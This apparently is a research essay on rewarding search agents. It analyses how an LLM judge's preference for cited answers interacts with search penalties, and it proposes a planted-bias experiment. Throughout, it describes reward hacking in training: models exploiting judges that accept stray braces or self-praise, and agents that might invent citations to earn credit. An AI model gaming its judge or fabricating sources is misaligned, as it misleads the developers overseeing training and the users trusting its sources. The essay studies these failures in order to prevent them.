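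The bonus is only 0.0045 per call for a fully correct answer. But Nong and colleagues normalize rewards within each group, so when every answer is fully correct, the number of calls can determine the whole advantage. A call penalty could cancel this bonus exactly, because both depend on the number of calls. A penalty of 0.05 per call would leave a net penalty of about 0.045 per call up to the 30th call. A call penalty can't cancel a judge's preference for answers that look sourced in the same way, because that preference depends on the answer's appearance.

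The trained 9-billion-parameter agent scored 2.1 to 8.7 points higher than its starting model on three search tests. We can't tell from these gains how much the bonus contributed, because the same training also gave the agent more room for long searches and removed old search results from its context.

*ParaAgent* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the strongest preference for evidence. Its agent finds and calls tools from a library of about 50,000, many of which supply outside data. A judge reads the task, the tool results and the answer, then checks whether the answer is complete and correct, whether the tool results support its claims, and whether those results contain enough evidence. An answer that passes all three checks earns 1.5. An answer to an information-seeking task earns −0.5 if it has no tool evidence.

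This rule is meant to stop plausible but unsupported answers from earning full reward, which makes sense when the answer depends on live data. It would be a bad way to teach a model when to use its memory. A correct closed-book answer to the question about Shannon's birth date would earn 2 points less than a searched one, and with a penalty of 0.05 per call, the searched answer would lose that advantage only after 40 calls. Yue and colleagues chose this preference, so it isn't a judge's bias, but a necessity-aware reward would still have to overcome it.

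### Which flaws training exploits

A judge can have a flaw that never affects training because the model never produces anything that triggers it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, published in November, predict which flaw a model will exploit first from its exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = \text{how often the model produces the pattern} \times \text{how often the judge wrongly accepts it}$$

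Researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems. Its only reward came from language models that compared its answers with a reference. Some of these judges accepted a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:" as a correct solution. The untrained model wrote such things only 19 times in 174,760 responses, so the researchers fine-tuned it to produce 14 of these patterns at different rates before reinforcement learning began.

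The model came to exploit at least one pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 of those runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only six. In the three runs without planted patterns, the model showed no exploitation within 300 steps.

None of these tests involved citations, which, unlike stray braces, are already common in post-trained models' answers. Suppose 20% of a model's answers contain a citation it never looked up, and the judge gives half of these undeserved credit. Each of Lyu and colleagues' training steps had 256 responses, so about 26 would get undeserved credit, and they saw exploitation start at exposures as low as 1.92 per step. The comparison is loose because their judges gave a useless answer full marks, while a bias toward sourced answers may add only a few hundredths to the score.

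Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems, which the untrained model solved about 17% of the time. On those, a response that tricks the judge may be the only one rewarded in its group, so it receives about 2.6 times the advantage it would get on easy problems. This seems to conflict with the calculation above, in which a small bonus has its full effect when every answer is correct, but the difference comes from the judge's scale. If a judge marks answers only as right or wrong, a citation can't raise a correct answer's score, so the bias matters only when it makes a wrong answer pass. The bias can also affect easy questions when the judge is able to score a sourced answer above a plain correct one. A coarser scale would therefore remove part of the problem without changing the judge's preferences.

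Fixing one flaw may lead the model to another. In several of Lyu and colleagues' runs, once one pattern had become common, a second pattern with a higher acceptance rate replaced it. By analogy, a model that had learned to search so that it had a link to cite might switch to inventing links once searches were penalized, but nobody has tested this with citations.

Wang, Hao and colleagues planted biases in the judge used to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model's reward was a clean score, from a judge without the planted bias, plus 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature, such as particular words or praise for its own answer. Because they recorded the clean score separately, they could see when the total reward was rising but the answers had stopped improving. This happened in six of eight combinations of bias and task, starting between training steps 68 and 478.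 On a test of health advice, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training with the clean judge and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise.

The model exploited a feature sooner if the feature already tended to appear in good answers early in training. This is probably true of sourced answers, since searching improves accuracy on most factual tests, so training might amplify a preference for them early. However, the planted bonuses ranged from 0.3 to 1.0, far above the 0.08 in the earlier example, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would exploit such a small bias, especially with a noisy judge.

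### Changing the judge

A search penalty can outweigh the judge's preference but doesn't remove it. The alternative is to change the judge's input or what it rewards. The next table gives the reward for three correct answers when the user hasn't asked for a source, again with λ = 0.05 and an original bonus of 0.08. These figures are also derived.

| How the judge treats citations | Memory, no citation | Memory, invented citation | One search, real citation |
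|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards any citation | 1.00 | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Sees only the short answer and a reference | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Sees the full answer with citations removed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Pays 0.08 only if the cited page supports the answer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| Reserves 0.3 of the reward for cited and supported claims | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Searches for evidence itself but still likes citations | 1.00 | 1.08 | 1.03 |

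A plain answer from memory scores higher than a searched one only in the second and third rows, and even there, discouraging invented citations would take a separate deduction.

Where a reference answer exists, the simplest remedy is to compare the short answer with it. This removes any reward for links or extra detail, but an LLM that makes the comparison can be flawed too. One of Lyu and colleagues' judges, R1-Distill-Verifier, accepted a lone brace as correct on 63% of problems. It was more accurate on ordinary answers than the model it came from (97.9% compared with 93.3%), yet models in training learned to exploit it in all three runs on hard problems, compared with only one run for the original model. Another judge, xVerify, accepted each of the 14 patterns on at most 0.4% of problems, and models didn't exploit it in any run. Developers should test a judge on the tricks a model might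 try as well as on ordinary answers.

Hiding citations and search logs from the judge extends the same idea to answers without a reference. In a similar setup by Zhang, Fan and colleagues, the agent writes its answer, explanation and citations in separate fields, and the correctness judge receives only the question, the accepted answers and the predicted answer. A second judge grades the citations. The researchers didn't compare this with a judge that received everything, so the benefit is unknown.

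Removing links would still leave any preference for length or precise-sounding detail. It would also keep the judge from detecting when an answer lacks sources the user asked for. Some judges also need the hidden material. ParaAgent's judge, for example, checks whether the answer misreports the tool results.

Checking the citations deals more directly with invented ones. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, break each training question into simple factual statements. A statement counts if the final response names the people or things involved, the pages it cites support the statement, and the statement connects to the final answer through other supported statements. The judge reads only page content that the agent retrieved during its search, so an invented address earns nothing. The reward is

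$$R = r_o\,(0.7 + 0.3\,\hat{r}_c)$$

where r_o is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and r̂_c is the share of statements that count, divided by the highest share in the group. A wrong answer therefore earns nothing for good citations. The check also uses at most 20 cited addresses, so that the agent can't collect credit by citing everything.

Training with this reward beat training with an outcome reward alone on all four search tests and at both model sizes, by 1.0 to 9.3 points when the models had 64,000 tokens. The questions were long chains of obscure facts, where a correct answer from memory was unlikely. On easy questions, the same reward would encourage unnecessary searches. A correct answer from memory cites nothing the agent has retrieved, so it earns 0.7, while a searched answer can earn 1. With a penalty of 0.05 per call, the agent would have to search six times before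 the penalty cancelled that difference. The check prevents made-up citations by requiring a search for each one, but a necessity-aware reward is meant to discourage searches the agent doesn't need. To achieve both goals, a developer would have to reward citations only when the user needs them.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues also penalize redundant citations, because an agent could otherwise cite every document it retrieved. One judge scores how fully the citations cover the facts behind the answer, and it also scores how many are irrelevant. The combined advantage is

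$$A = 2\,A_{\text{correct}} + 3\,A_{\text{coverage}} - A_{\text{redundant}}$$

with each part normalized separately within the group. The last term discourages padding, but the second has more weight than correctness. Suppose half of a group gives the right answer from memory without citations, and the other half cites all the right documents, with no irrelevant ones, but misreads them. The right answers get 2 − 3 = −1 and the wrong ones get −2 + 3 = +1. This case is probably rare, since an agent that finds all the evidence will usually answer correctly. Paying for citations only when the answer is correct, as *Chaining the Evidence* does, rules it out.

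The last remedy lets the judge search. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), the judge first decides from memory whether an answer is correct. If its uncertainty is above a threshold, it reads the top three web results for the question and decides again. If it is still too uncertain, it gives no verdict. The researchers set both thresholds using questions with known answers, so that the share of wrong verdicts should stay below a chosen limit.

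With the error rate limited to 20%, searching let an 8-billion-parameter Qwen judge give a verdict on 82% of Natural Questions answers, up from 7%. With a limit of 5%, none of the four judges gave a verdict on more than about 1% of those answers. Searching made the judges less certain in 14–29% of cases. On two of the test sets, the same queries returned largely different pages three months later, but the thresholds still kept the error rate within the limit.

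A judge like this would be less likely to reject a searched answer because its own memory was out of date, if it was uncertain enough to look something up. It might still prefer answers with citations, because a judge can know that two answers are correct and score the one with a link higher. Badshah and colleagues avoid that problem by asking the judge only whether an answer is right or wrong. They also used the judge for evaluation, not as a training reward. Their error limit relies on new answers resembling the ones used to set the thresholds. Training changes the answers, so a developer would need to set the thresholds again as the model learned.

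### A test with a planted bias

None of these studies trained a search agent with both a biased judge and a necessity-aware reward. Adding a known bonus to a clean score would suit such an experiment well. The agent should start out able both to search and to answer from memory.

Researchers could use short factual questions with reference answers, half of which the model can answer without searching. Exact match against the reference answers would give a score unaffected by the judge's preference for sourced answers. The researchers would then combine three versions of that preference with three ways of treating search calls.

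| Planted bias | Treatment of search calls |
|---|---|
| None | No penalty |
| 0.08 for any citation, real or invented | 0.05 for every call in a correct answer |
| 0.08 for having searched | 0.05 per call, only if the model can answer without searching |

Running each combination three times would take 27 runs, fewer than the 36 main runs in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, although search agents cost more to train. The formula predicts that with a bonus of 0.02, the preference reverses on questions the model always gets right. Repeating the runs that have both a bias and a penalty, but with this bonus, would test that prediction.

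To test whether a search penalty cancels the judge's bias toward sourced answers, researchers should measure accuracy and search rates separately for questions the model can and can't answer from memory. They should also measure the share of citations that point to pages the model never retrieved. If the penalty cancels the bias, searches on questions the model can answer from memory should fall to the level seen in runs without a planted bias, and citations to unretrieved pages shouldn't increase. If searches fall but those citations increase, the model is still earning the bonus for sourced answers, but by citing pages it hasn't retrieved.

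Some prompts should ask for a source, to test whether the penalty also stops the model from searching when the user needs a citation. A last set of runs could replace the planted bonus with an ordinary LLM judge and keep exact match as a hidden check on accuracy. The planted bonus is the same every time, so a model can probably exploit it more easily than a real judge's uneven preferences.
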